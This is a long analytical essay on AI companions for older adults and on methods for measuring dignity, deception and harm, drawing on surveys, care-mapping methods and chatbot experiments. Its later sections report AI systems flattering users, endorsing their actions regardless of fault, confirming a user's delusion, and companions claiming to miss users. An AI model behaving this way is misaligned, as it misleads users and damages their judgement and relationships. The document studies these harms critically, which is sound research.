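Berridge, Zhou and colleagues surveyed American volunteers aged 25 to 88 in June 2020, and *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (2023) analyses 825 responses. When asked whether a talking artificial companion would make them feel less lonely if they were lonely, 68.7 percent of respondents said probably or definitely not. These answers are predictions, and trials like the one in Tokyo are a better way to find out whether a companion reduces loneliness.

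The other main question asked people to imagine having dementia and say how comfortable they would be if the person supporting them let them believe that an artificial companion was human. Overall, 69.3 percent said they would be uncomfortable, as did 73 percent of those aged 65 or over.

These answers have more direct moral weight than the forecasts about loneliness because they record how people want others to treat them. If a woman has said she does not want her family to deceive her in this way, deceiving her later overrides a wish she expressed while she could still think it through. The survey therefore gives carers a reason not to presume consent when they don't know what someone wanted. It does not justify a ban, since about 31 percent of respondents were comfortable with the idea.

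The survey also leaves open the hard question of whether a person's earlier or present wishes should count. None of the respondents was living with dementia, and 16 commented that if they were, they would have no opinion or would not care. A woman who objected to an artificial companion at 70 may be delighted with it at 85. Some philosophers would follow her earlier wish because it reflected her considered values, while others would follow her present happiness, and surveying more people would not settle that disagreement. Berridge and colleagues also asked only about mistaking a machine for a human being, so their results provide little evidence about a user who knows that the companion is a machine but believes that it misses her.

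### Should older people decide by deliberating?

Sparrow and Sparrow propose judging robot care by whether the people it is meant to serve would endorse it in a deliberative poll. Organisers of such a poll gather a representative sample of a community, give them time and access to experts, and then ask them to vote. Here, older people would question both robotics researchers and critics, and compare robots with realistic alternatives, including human care and research into improving it. Sparrow and Sparrow predict that such a poll would reject most of the proposed uses.

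This proposal would be a clear improvement on asking people what they think of a video. Participants could discover that a robot cannot do what they had assumed, or that another option exists. But it fits badly with Sparrow and Sparrow's own objection to deception. If people have a duty to see the world as it is, a vote does not remove that duty. If a robot harms a woman by making her believe it loves her, she suffers the same harm whether or not her neighbours approved the purchase. Polls are better suited to deciding how to spend public money, because citizens have a right to a say in that even if they choose badly.

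Two German panels have tried something similar. *Citizens' declaration on robotics in geriatric care* (Sakowsky, 2024) describes a citizens' conference in Potsdam, whose organisers invited 3,500 randomly selected residents and chose 25 from those willing to take part. Over three weekends the participants questioned experts and tried out robots. Their 20 demands included that robots should support human care and never replace it, that nobody should have to accept one, and that staff should supervise human-like robots if residents might mistake them for people. They also wanted people to be able to record their wishes about robots in a legally secure form, such as a living will, which would help with the problem that Berridge and colleagues' survey raises.

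A larger assembly in North Rhine-Westphalia was more enthusiastic. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026), 78 residents met on eight days between April and June 2026 and recommended using robots widely in nursing homes to relieve staff. They also asked for more multigenerational housing and neighbourhood meeting places.

Neither result refutes Sparrow and Sparrow's prediction, since they too accept robots that help staff without replacing them, and neither panel carried out their test. The Potsdam participants were of different ages, and the other assembly was open to anyone over 15, so many members were deciding about other people's care. Only 7.5 percent of those invited to the larger assembly applied, and they may have been unusually interested in technology or care. The questions also favoured robots. The larger assembly was asked how digital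 progress and AI could support a self-determined old age, which assumes that they can. The Potsdam participants discussed what good care should look like and under what conditions social robots could have a place in it, according to BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Bürgerrat zur Robotik in der Altenpflege*.

A panel of only older people is feasible. Flores-Castillo, García-Peña and colleagues ran one in Mexico (*Citizens' Jury as a Strategy to Increase Social Participation Among Older People*, 2025). Its 27 members, mostly in their sixties, spent two days choosing priorities for research on ageing. A panel on robot care should include people who need daily help, and its members should live with the robot for some weeks before they vote.

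Members should also know what else the money could buy. If a robot costs a council £1,200 a year and an hour of visiting costs £20, the same money would pay for 60 hours of visits a year, or a little over an hour a week. The organisers could hold secret votes before and after the discussion and ask members to write down their reasons. If support for robots fell once people learned about the visits, the earlier support would have depended partly on not knowing the alternative.

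Even a well-run panel can decide only which services the council offers. If 20 of 25 members choose robots, they have not consented on behalf of the other five. The council would still need to keep some money for visits to people who, like Gwen, do not want to talk to a machine.

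## Can scales and trained observers measure dignity?

A council that buys robots after a citizens' vote still has to find out how the robots affect the people who get them. It could give those people a questionnaire about dignity or send an observer. Most questionnaires record whether people feel their dignity is intact, and people who do not know they are being deceived will usually say it is. An observer can record an act that nobody complained about, but only if people have agreed beforehand which acts count as harms to dignity.

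### What a dignity score would have to track

Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what its makers say it measures. Consistent readings show that an instrument is reliable, but not that it is valid. A bathroom scale, for example, gives almost the same reading each time you step on it, but it would be a poor test of fitness because it doesn't distinguish muscle from fat.

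To test a scale's validity, researchers check whether its questions cover the whole concept, whether its scores correlate with scores on related questionnaires, and whether its scores differ between groups that ought to differ. Comparing groups is the most useful check for dignity. Suppose two care homes are alike except that the manager of one has hidden cameras in the bathrooms. On almost any account of dignity, that manager is wronging the residents. If both homes get the same average score, the scale measures how residents feel about their treatment rather than how staff treat them. Comparing the scale with older questionnaires would not expose this problem, because residents who don't know about the cameras would answer those without that knowledge too.

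AI researchers have few measures of dignity. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems live up to ethical principles. About 90 percent concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The rest covered seven other principles, including dignity, and every dignity measure assessed the exchange between a user and the system's output. Such measures cannot detect what happens outside that exchange, such as a user's son no longer visiting or the company selling transcripts of the conversations.

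For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who test AI systems professionally about tests for content that demeans or stereotypes social groups. Many had rejected published tests because nobody had clearly defined what the tests were supposed to measure. One had examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. A dignity test could fail in the same way if it only counted polite phrases.

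### What the questionnaires ask

Care researchers have worked on dignity for longer. The table gives a typical item from four kinds of questionnaire.

| Instrument | Sample item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Patient Dignity Inventory | Feeling that I am a burden to others | 1 (not a problem) to 5 (an overwhelming problem), for 25 items |
| Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) | How the way you are helped and treated makes you think and feel about yourself | Four answers, from "better" to "completely undermines", each with a weight |
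| ICECAP-O | How much of the love and friendship that you want you can have | Four answers, from all to none, each with a weight |
| Dehumanization scales | I felt mechanical and cold, like a robot | Degree of agreement |

The Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and colleagues published the Patient Dignity Inventory in 2008 for people near the end of life. In their study of 253 patients, its reliability was good: the items were highly consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.93, where 1 is the maximum), and patients gave similar answers when asked again (a correlation of 0.85). But the inventory measures what Chochinov calls dignity-related distress, and its items include feeling anxious and worrying about the future. A patient whose nurses treat him impeccably may score badly because he is frightened. One item does ask about not being treated with respect or understanding, but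 the patient rates how much of a problem this is for him, so disrespect he hasn't noticed scores 1 (not a problem).

ASCOT, from the University of Kent, comes closer because its dignity question is about the effect of care. It covers seven other areas of life as well, such as safety, food and control over daily life. Its developers asked members of the public which situations they thought best and worst, and turned the choices into weights. The four answers on dignity are worth 0.847, 0.637, 0.295 and 0.263. An evaluator adds up a person's eight weights and converts the sum:

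ASCOT score = 0.203 × (sum of the eight weights) − 0.466

A score of 1 is the best possible state, and 0 is a state that people judged no better than being dead. Suppose a resident used to say that the way staff treat her does not affect how she sees herself, and now says that it sometimes undermines it. Her score falls by 0.203 × (0.637 − 0.295), or about 0.07. Going from the best answer on dignity to the worst lowers the score by 0.12, compared with 0.20 for control over daily life. The weights let a council compare an offence to dignity with worse meals, but only if the resident has noticed the offence, so nobody's score would change in the home with the hidden cameras.

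ICECAP-O, a British questionnaire for older people, is based on the capability approach, which was meant to avoid the problem of adaptive preferences, but the wording of its question on attachment brings the problem back. The other four questions cover security, role, enjoyment and control, and the best answer to any of them adds less to the score than the best answer on attachment. The attachment answers are worth 0.254, 0.233, 0.134 and −0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they refer to the love and friendship "that I want". If the 84-year-old woman has stopped wanting visitors, she can truthfully say that she has all the friendship she wants, and she gets the same 0.254 as someone who has visitors every weekend.

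Dehumanization scales mostly follow the psychologist Nick Haslam, who distinguished between likening people to machines, by denying them warmth and feeling, and likening them to animals, by denying them reason and refinement. Some scales have people report how they felt during an encounter, and these miss the same harms as the Patient Dignity Inventory. Others have them rate how human somebody else seems. In experiments that Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill published in 2024, people who had considered AI systems with strong social and emotional abilities then rated human beings as less human. A scale of this second kind can detect a change that the user would not think to report. But it measures the user's attitude to other people, and an evaluator would need separate evidence that she treats them worse.

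### How genuine did Ami Chat seem?

Authenticity scales have the same weakness. Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design invited 140 people aged 60 to 89 to talk to Ami Chat, a chatbot they built for older users. It speaks aloud in short, colloquial phrases, and its avatar is a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. The participants then rated it and said whether they would want to use a social chatbot in daily life.

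According to Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*, common predictors of whether older people will adopt a technology, such as ease of use and health, explained 26 percent of the variation in their intentions to use the chatbot. Three ratings of its social qualities explained a further 27 percent: how human it seemed, how much the exchange resembled a conversation with a friend, and its "authenticity", meaning how genuine and responsive it felt. People who found the chatbot more authentic were keener to use it, but those who found it more human were less keen, once the researchers had accounted for how much the exchange resembled a conversation with a friend.

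Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) quotes the study's lead researcher, Yow Wei Quin, as saying that people may not want "chatbots that pretend to be people." That may be right, although an experiment by Rüth and Eifler (2026) found that people were slightly more willing to use social chatbots that were more human-like. The authenticity rating measures an impression, which is sensible to collect for predicting who will use a chatbot. The Asia Research News headline goes further by describing chatbots as genuine, but nobody checked whether what Ami Chat told people about itself was true.

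A validity check would be easy to run. Half the participants could talk to a version that reminisces about a childhood in Singapore, and the other half to a version that says, when asked, that it is software and had no childhood. If people rate the first version as more authentic, high scores partly reward lying. The researchers could add this comparison to their planned follow-up, which will track users at home over longer periods because the first study recorded impressions from a single session.

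### Recording acts instead of feelings

The British psychologist Tom Kitwood studied people with dementia, who often cannot fill in a questionnaire, by watching how others treated them. In 1997 he listed 17 kinds of behaviour that undermine a person and called the pattern "malignant social psychology." The list includes treachery (deceiving someone to distract or control them), infantilisation, ignoring, mockery and outpacing (speaking or acting too fast for someone to follow). Kitwood meant that the effects were malignant, but he thought most carers who did these things were kind people who had picked up bad habits.

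Kitwood also helped to create Dementia Care Mapping, a method for recording such behaviour. A trained "mapper" sits in a shared room, watches several residents, and writes down two codes for each of them every five minutes. *A Pilot Study of the Impact of NHS Patient Transportation* describes the eighth version of the method, in which the first code is one of 23 letters for what the resident is doing, such as F for eating or U ("Unresponded to") for seeking attention and getting none. The second is a number from −5 to +5 for the resident's mood and engagement. In the trial reported in *Individual music therapy for managing neuropsychiatric symptoms for people with dementia*, a research assistant watched for two hours over lunch, recording 24 pairs of codes per resident, and the researchers combined the numbers into a well-being score.

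Mappers keep a separate record of what staff do. When a carer talks over a resident's head, the mapper logs a "personal detraction", and when a carer comforts her, a "personal enhancer". The mapper logs these whether or not the resident objects or even notices. If a carer tells a resident that her dead husband is on his way and she is delighted, the mapper gives her a high score for mood and still records the carer's lie as "treachery". None of the questionnaires in the table above would record her mood and the lie separately.

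*A personhood and citizenship training workshop for care home staff* notes that researchers have reported the eighth version of Dementia Care Mapping to be valid and reliable. Mappers need advanced training before they may map for research, and *Effects of Dementia Care Mapping on well‐being and quality of life* gives the required agreement with other mappers as at least 0.8. A mapper could meet that requirement without being reliable about detractions such as deception. Suppose two mappers watch the same resident for two hours and each logs one deception, but in different five-minute periods. They agree about deception in 22 of the 24 periods, or 92 percent, but they do not agree on either deception. An evaluator who cares about rare acts should check how often mappers agree on those acts in particular.

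### Which codes would a robot get?

A mapper who sees a resident chatting with a robot has to choose between letter codes for interacting with other people, relating to an object, and talking when nobody else is there. Her choice determines whether an afternoon with the robot is recorded as company, which is what critics and defenders of care robots disagree about.

The list of detractions is easier to apply, as the following invented examples show.

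| Detraction | Something a mapper might see |
|---|---|
| Treachery | A carer says that the robot has been crying for her, so that she will sit down |
| Withholding | She asks a carer to stay and talk, and the carer switches on the robot and leaves |
| Ignoring | Two carers discuss the robot's battery across her lap |
| Outpacing | The robot asks its next question before she has answered the last one |
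| Infantilisation | The robot praises her in baby talk for finishing her soup |

In the last two cases no member of staff did anything. Dementia Care Mapping records how staff behave towards residents, so a mapper who followed the method strictly would leave these cases out, and a home's record could improve if robots, rather than staff, condescended to residents. An evaluator could add a column for what the robot does and another for who wrote or approved its script.

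Mappers would still disagree about treachery. If a robot says "I missed you", one may log a deception and another may see a harmless greeting, like a doll saying "Mama." Kitwood's theory offers only limited help. *Proposing a multi-method phenomenological approach in exploring the perceived daily life experiences* quotes him as saying that treating someone as a person, or failing to, has "empirically testable" consequences, and his list includes detractions because they tend to make people worse off. If residents who hear "I missed you" every day remain as well as those who don't, Kitwood would have a reason to take the phrase off the list. A critic who thinks the lie wrongs residents anyway would want to keep it, but would need a reason other than its effect on their well-being.

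The method also works best where several people sit in one room. To map the 84-year-old woman's use of her robot, an observer would have to sit in her kitchen for hours, and that company could change how she uses it.

### What women report and what observers record

Observers are worth paying for only if they find things that people would not report. Researchers have tested this in maternity wards by having someone watch a birth and then asking the mother about it. The table compares the share of women who reported an event with the share for whom an observer recorded it.

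| Event | Study | Observers | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of six kinds of mistreatment | Dey and colleagues, India | 22.4% | 9.1% |
| Pushing hard on the abdomen | Dey and colleagues, India | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| No skilled attendant at the birth | Umar and colleagues, Nigeria | 15% | 7% |
| Any physical abuse | Mehrtash and colleagues, three African countries | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Stigma or discrimination | Mehrtash and colleagues, three African countries | 0.6% | 3.7% |

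For *Discordance in self-report and observation data on mistreatment of women by providers* (2017), Dey, Shakya and colleagues sent trained nurses to observe births in 81 public clinics in Uttar Pradesh, and interviewed 875 of the mothers at home two to four weeks later. The nurses recorded mistreatment about two and a half times as often as the women did. Cases that only the nurse recorded were more common when the woman had married young and when the person delivering the baby was older. Dey and colleagues suggest that women who are used to harsh treatment from their elders may not see it as mistreatment. They also say that the nurses may have recorded too much mistreatment because they were looking for bad care, and that a woman in labour may not be able to tell how hard someone is pushing.

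*Measurement of respectful maternity care in exit interviews following facility childbirth* (Umar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022), the Nigerian study, reports that women also credited their carers with things observers had not seen. Observers recorded staff asking 25 percent of women which position they wanted to give birth in, while 62 percent of the women said that staff had asked them. The team that had watched the births also conducted the interviews, in the clinic, so some women may have been reluctant to criticise.

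The time and place of an interview seem to strongly affect how much mistreatment people report. Sando, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of disrespect and abuse during facility-based childbirth in urban Tanzania*, interviewed 1,914 women a few hours after they had given birth in a Dar es Salaam hospital, and 15 percent reported disrespect or abuse. Four to six weeks later, the researchers interviewed 64 women at home, and 70 percent reported it. The second group was small, and the first interview may have prompted them to reflect on their treatment. Even so, an evaluator who interviews care-home residents in the lounge an hour after a robot has left should not expect them to report every harm.

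The wording of a question also affects what people report. In *Mistreatment during facility-based childbirth in Benin City, Nigeria*, Eluobaju, Okonofua and colleagues (2026) gave 656 women a list of specific acts, and 89.5 percent reported at least one that the researchers classed as mistreatment. Only 2.6 percent described their own experience as mistreatment. Either most of these women had come to accept bad treatment or the researchers' definition was too broad, and we can't tell which from the two percentages. Asking about specific acts at least lets both sides argue about which ones count as mistreatment. Evaluators could similarly ask users of an AI companion whether it has ever told them it was lonely, which is easier to answer than whether it respects them.

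General questions about dignity do especially badly. *Measuring respectful maternal and newborn care in Nepal* (Basnet, Sacks and colleagues, 2025) compared observations and interviews for 22,832 births. Observers judged that staff had treated 96.4 percent of the women with respect, and 99.0 percent of the women said the same. The two sources agreed in 95.4 percent of cases, which Basnet and colleagues count as near-perfect. But with so many favourable answers, the sources would have agreed in about 95.5 percent of cases even if their answers were unrelated (0.964 × 0.990 + 0.036 × 0.010). The agreement is therefore no evidence that they identified the same women as disrespected. On a more specific matter, observers saw staff obtain consent in only 47.3 percent of cases, while 78.8 percent of women said that staff had kept them adequately informed, though the two questions were not identical.

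### Correcting for under-reporting

If researchers know how often people fail to report something, they can estimate how often it really happens. They need two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people who experienced the event and report it. Specificity is the share of people who did not experience it and correctly say that they did not. The reported rate then consists of true reports and false alarms:

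Reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 14 percent of a companion robot's users say that staff have misled them about it, and that earlier research put the sensitivity of such reports at 0.40 and their specificity at 0.95. The estimated share of users who were misled is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 ÷ 0.35, or about 26 percent. If 257 of 1,000 users were misled, about 103 of them would say so, and about 37 of the other 743 would say so by mistake, for a total of 140 reports, or 14 percent.

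These values are realistic. For six bad experiences, Umar and colleagues found that women's reports had a sensitivity between 32 and 74 percent and a specificity between 97 and 100 percent. The counts that Dey and colleagues give imply about 24 and 95 percent. But the result changes a lot with small changes in the inputs:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate if 14% report |
|---|---|---|
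| 0.40 | 0.95 | 26% |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 13% |
| 0.24 | 0.95 | 47% |

An evaluator therefore cannot apply figures from Nigerian maternity wards to a companion robot in Leeds. She would have to observe a random sample of the robot's own users, with their permission, and compare the observers' notes with what the users say. She would then know roughly how many users had been misled, but not which of those who reported nothing had been.

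Sensitivity and specificity can be measured only against a source that everyone accepts as correct about what happened. Dey and colleagues' figures imply low sensitivity only if the nurses were right. In *Comparing observed occurrence of mistreatment during childbirth with women’s self-report*, Mehrtash, Bohren and colleagues (2023) made the opposite assumption. They regard the woman as the expert on her own experience, so they used the answers of 1,536 women in Ghana, Guinea and Nigeria to test the observers.

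In that study, the totals for physical abuse are similar, with 225 women according to the observers and 190 according to the women themselves, but only 83 women appear in both. If the women were right, the observers missed more than half of those who were abused. If the observers were right, almost two-thirds of the abused women did not report it. A video could in principle settle whether a woman was slapped. Stigma is harder to verify because a remark may insult a woman for reasons that a stranger in the room would not understand. The observers noticed stigma towards two of the 57 women who reported it.

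Disputes about dignity and AI are often like the stigma cases, and sometimes worse, because people can agree on every event and still disagree about what to count. Suppose an AI companion told 300 of its 1,000 users that it missed them, and 40 of those users believed it. An evaluator who thinks any such pretence offends dignity will put the true rate at 30 percent. One who objects only when the user is taken in will put it at 4 percent, and one who thinks comforting words wrong nobody will put it at zero. Each could train observers to apply her rule with excellent agreement, calculate a sensitivity, and correct the users' reports, but the three corrected rates would still differ because the evaluators disagree about what counts as an offence to dignity.

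The correction is still useful for narrower questions, such as how many users have heard the companion claim to miss them, or how many believe it. Observers or software that searches the conversations can count the users who heard the claim, and a few well-chosen questions can establish how many believe it. An evaluator who reports a rate of "dignity violations" should also publish these counts and the rule she used to derive the rate from them, so that a reader who rejects the rule can still use the counts.

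## What do chatbot logs and experiments show that user ratings miss?

The companies that run chatbots hold transcripts of users' conversations. Researchers can use them to count how often a companion chatbot told users it missed them, and to compare what it said with the ratings users gave it. But transcripts don't record what happens after a user closes the app, and researchers need experiments to learn how that user would have fared with a different chatbot or with none.

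### Looking for harm in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a person comes away with false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really hers, or acts against her own values. The last two are failures of authenticity, in the sense that the person's choices are not her own.

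People seldom state their values in a chat, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was the kind that could have one of these effects. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations where disempowerment was unlikely to be relevant, such as most coding help. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In moderate and severe cases, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret. The table combines these results with the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

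| What the chatbot may distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only its moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

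Severe cases are rare partly because people use Claude so much for work. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

These rates are rough estimates. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every conversation "mild" would fall outside that range only on the severe ones. False alarms also matter more when cases are this rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, those errors alone would account for about two-thirds of the 1 in 1,300 rate.

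The model also had only the user's side of any quarrel. If a woman asks whether her boyfriend is manipulating her and Claude says yes, the coder can tell that Claude had too little evidence to say so, but not whether Claude was right.

To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than transcripts. The summaries suggest that users mostly got what they asked for. Many asked what to say to someone they were dating and sent Claude's lines word for word. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners, former partners or relatives, and many regretted it at once, with some saying "It wasn't me." In another group of about 50, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and acted on them, sometimes by ending relationships, and most expressed no regret.

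The researchers then applied the same coding to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but it stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

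The low ratings for distorted actions are unsurprising, since the model used regret as one sign of them. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. Users cannot mark a chatbot down for an error they have not noticed. The high ratings do not prove that people like being misled, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who press the rating buttons may also differ from other users.

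### Flattery and apologies

Experiments can supply the missing comparison between replies that endorse a user's actions and replies that criticise them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or criticise their actions.

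After these live chats, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale for being in the right, and half a point lower for willingness to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

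A company that chose between these chatbots by user ratings would pick the flattering one. The ratings would leave out the effect on the friend who never got an apology, because nobody asks her to rate the chatbot.

Whether the user is worse off depends on whether she had something to apologise for. Reddit users agreed that she did in the imagined disputes, but nobody checked this in the live chats. A woman whose flatmate bullies her may be better off hearing that it was not her fault. Cheng and colleagues also did not test a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may have come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic.

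### What happens over several weeks?

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none for their three-week main trial. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

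At the end of the experiment, people who used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. Users of the flattering chatbot also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the person they complained about more, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that the chatbot had turned users against the people in their lives they complained about.

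The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned it only as an exploratory measure. They had also picked topics on which flattery was likely to do damage. If the effect is real, users feel the harm but have no reason to connect it with the chatbot. A woman who finds her talks with her sister a little less satisfying than before will probably blame her sister. Her rating of the chatbot would then miss a loss that a hedonist would count. Users might even rate the flattering chatbot higher. When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6 percent most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one, often because they felt it understood them best.

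Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report results on loneliness and social contact from the four-week ChatGPT trial in which discussing personal matters made people more eager to confide in an AI. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. But they chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes a day.

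In the trial's best-known result, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were at the start. Heavy use may have caused this, but the researchers did not randomize how long people used ChatGPT, so there could be other explanations. For example, someone whose marriage was failing during the trial might have talked to ChatGPT more and seen less of her friends. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial is weak evidence about people who spend two hours a night with a companion chatbot.

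The randomized comparisons found much smaller differences. Voice users ended 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely, on a scale from 1 to 4, than text users who had spent the same time with ChatGPT. This comparison is not fully random, because matching users by time compares different sorts of people. People assigned to voice used ChatGPT for longer, so someone who typed for six minutes a day was probably keener on it than someone who spoke for six minutes.

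Across the whole trial, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell a little over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Sharma and colleagues report that other randomized trials, by Kirk and colleagues (2025) and Luettgau and colleagues (2025), found no discernible long-term improvement in psychological or social well-being.

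None of these results gives a substitution rate, meaning how much human company people lose per hour with a chatbot. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Ibrahim and colleagues report differences in time with others only between kinds of chatbot. Their result suggests that a chatbot's flattery does not make people see less of their friends within three weeks, but it doesn't show whether having a chatbot at all does.

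### Do warnings protect people?

If users like flattery because they do not recognise it, a company could tell them about it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked about a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The table gives each banner's effect compared with no label, as Cohen's d, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the last two columns.

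| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | No clear change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| It may agree with you when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| The same, and this can harm relationships | −0.16 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

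The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to return. The warnings had no clear effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. The researchers conclude that warnings may offer a false sense of protection.

The results rule out a large benefit from the warnings, but the contrast in the paper's title is less certain. The researchers decided beforehand that effects smaller than 0.15 would not matter. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for both explicit warnings extend past 0.15, to about the size of the fall in trust. A warning might therefore slightly weaken the flattery's effect on that belief.

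The banners were also vague. A user who read "It may agree with you when you are wrong" could still suppose that she was right this time. It would be more informative to tell her that the researchers had instructed this chatbot to call her behaviour reasonable whatever she had done. Participants learned this at the end, after they had answered all the questions. Asking them the same questions again then would have tested whether disclosure changed their answers.

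### What does a disclosure test reveal?

Most researchers studying disclosure have compared groups told different things about whether a person or an AI wrote something, instead of asking the same people before and after telling them. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written a reply and others that an AI had. The replies were identical, and an AI had written them all. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the writer's integrity 1.09 points more and were more willing to come back. Yin, Jia and Wakslak similarly reported in 2024 that AI can help people feel heard, but that an AI label weakens the effect.

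A critic of AI companions can see the drop as a hidden loss, because the reader wanted someone to have understood her and learns from the label that nobody did. A defender can see it as prejudice, since the same words helped her until she learned where they came from.

The drop in rated quality fits the defender's interpretation better, because a label does not make a paragraph less clear. But the drop may not be pure prejudice. Readers who cannot check advice have to judge it partly by its source. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots side with the person asking far more often than people do, so it is reasonable to trust an AI adviser less.

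To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask readers of the same reply whether it was clear and whether they felt that someone cared. Who wrote the reply shouldn't affect the first answer, but it may reasonably affect the second. If ratings fall only on the second question, readers have probably lost something they valued. If ratings fall equally on both, readers have probably marked the whole reply down because a machine wrote it.

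A second safeguard is to vary what people learn about the writer. For example, everyone could receive the same fairly general reply to a message about a bereavement, then hear one of three accounts of where it came from.

| What the reader learns | If she missed someone's attention | If she is prejudiced against machines |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer read her message and wrote the reply | No drop | No drop |
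| A volunteer skimmed her message and sent a stock reply | Drop | No drop |
| An AI wrote the reply | Drop | Drop |

The second row helps distinguish the two explanations because the human being is still there but the attention is not. Both explanations would presumably apply in part to many people. The researchers should repeat the questions two weeks later, since part of the first reaction may be embarrassment or anger at having been fooled. They should also record beforehand what each person hopes to get from the exchange, so that they can judge the drop against that person's aims.

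Even a clean result leaves room for disagreement about welfare. A woman may understand that the AI's reply was as good as a person's and still wish a person had written it. On a desire theory, that wish counts even if others call it a prejudice, and it can be set aside only if it rests on a false belief, such as that an AI must have sent everybody the same reply. A hedonist would say the reply did her good until someone told her an AI had written it, and that the disclosure did the harm.

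Most users of companion apps already know that they are talking to an AI, which may be why the plainest banner in the warning-label experiment had no effect. An evaluator has to tell these users something else, for example that the company tested which goodbye messages kept people online longest.

A user who says she is not bothered by such a fact was probably not relying on its being false, but the system may still influence her. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less, but the reply influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

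### "Made with AI" and the feeling that the work is one's own

Ratings can also miss a loss that people would readily report if asked. In three studies, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 651 Americans and Britons to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and to rate how authentic they had felt while making each.

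In the second study, which had 250 British participants, authenticity averaged 6.21 out of 7 for work made alone and 4.97 for work made with AI. Ratings of the work's quality differed much less, at 5.38 and 4.92. A developer who asked only about quality would have missed most of the loss these participants reported. They also reported more guilt and shame about the AI-assisted work, although the average was below 2 on a seven-point scale.

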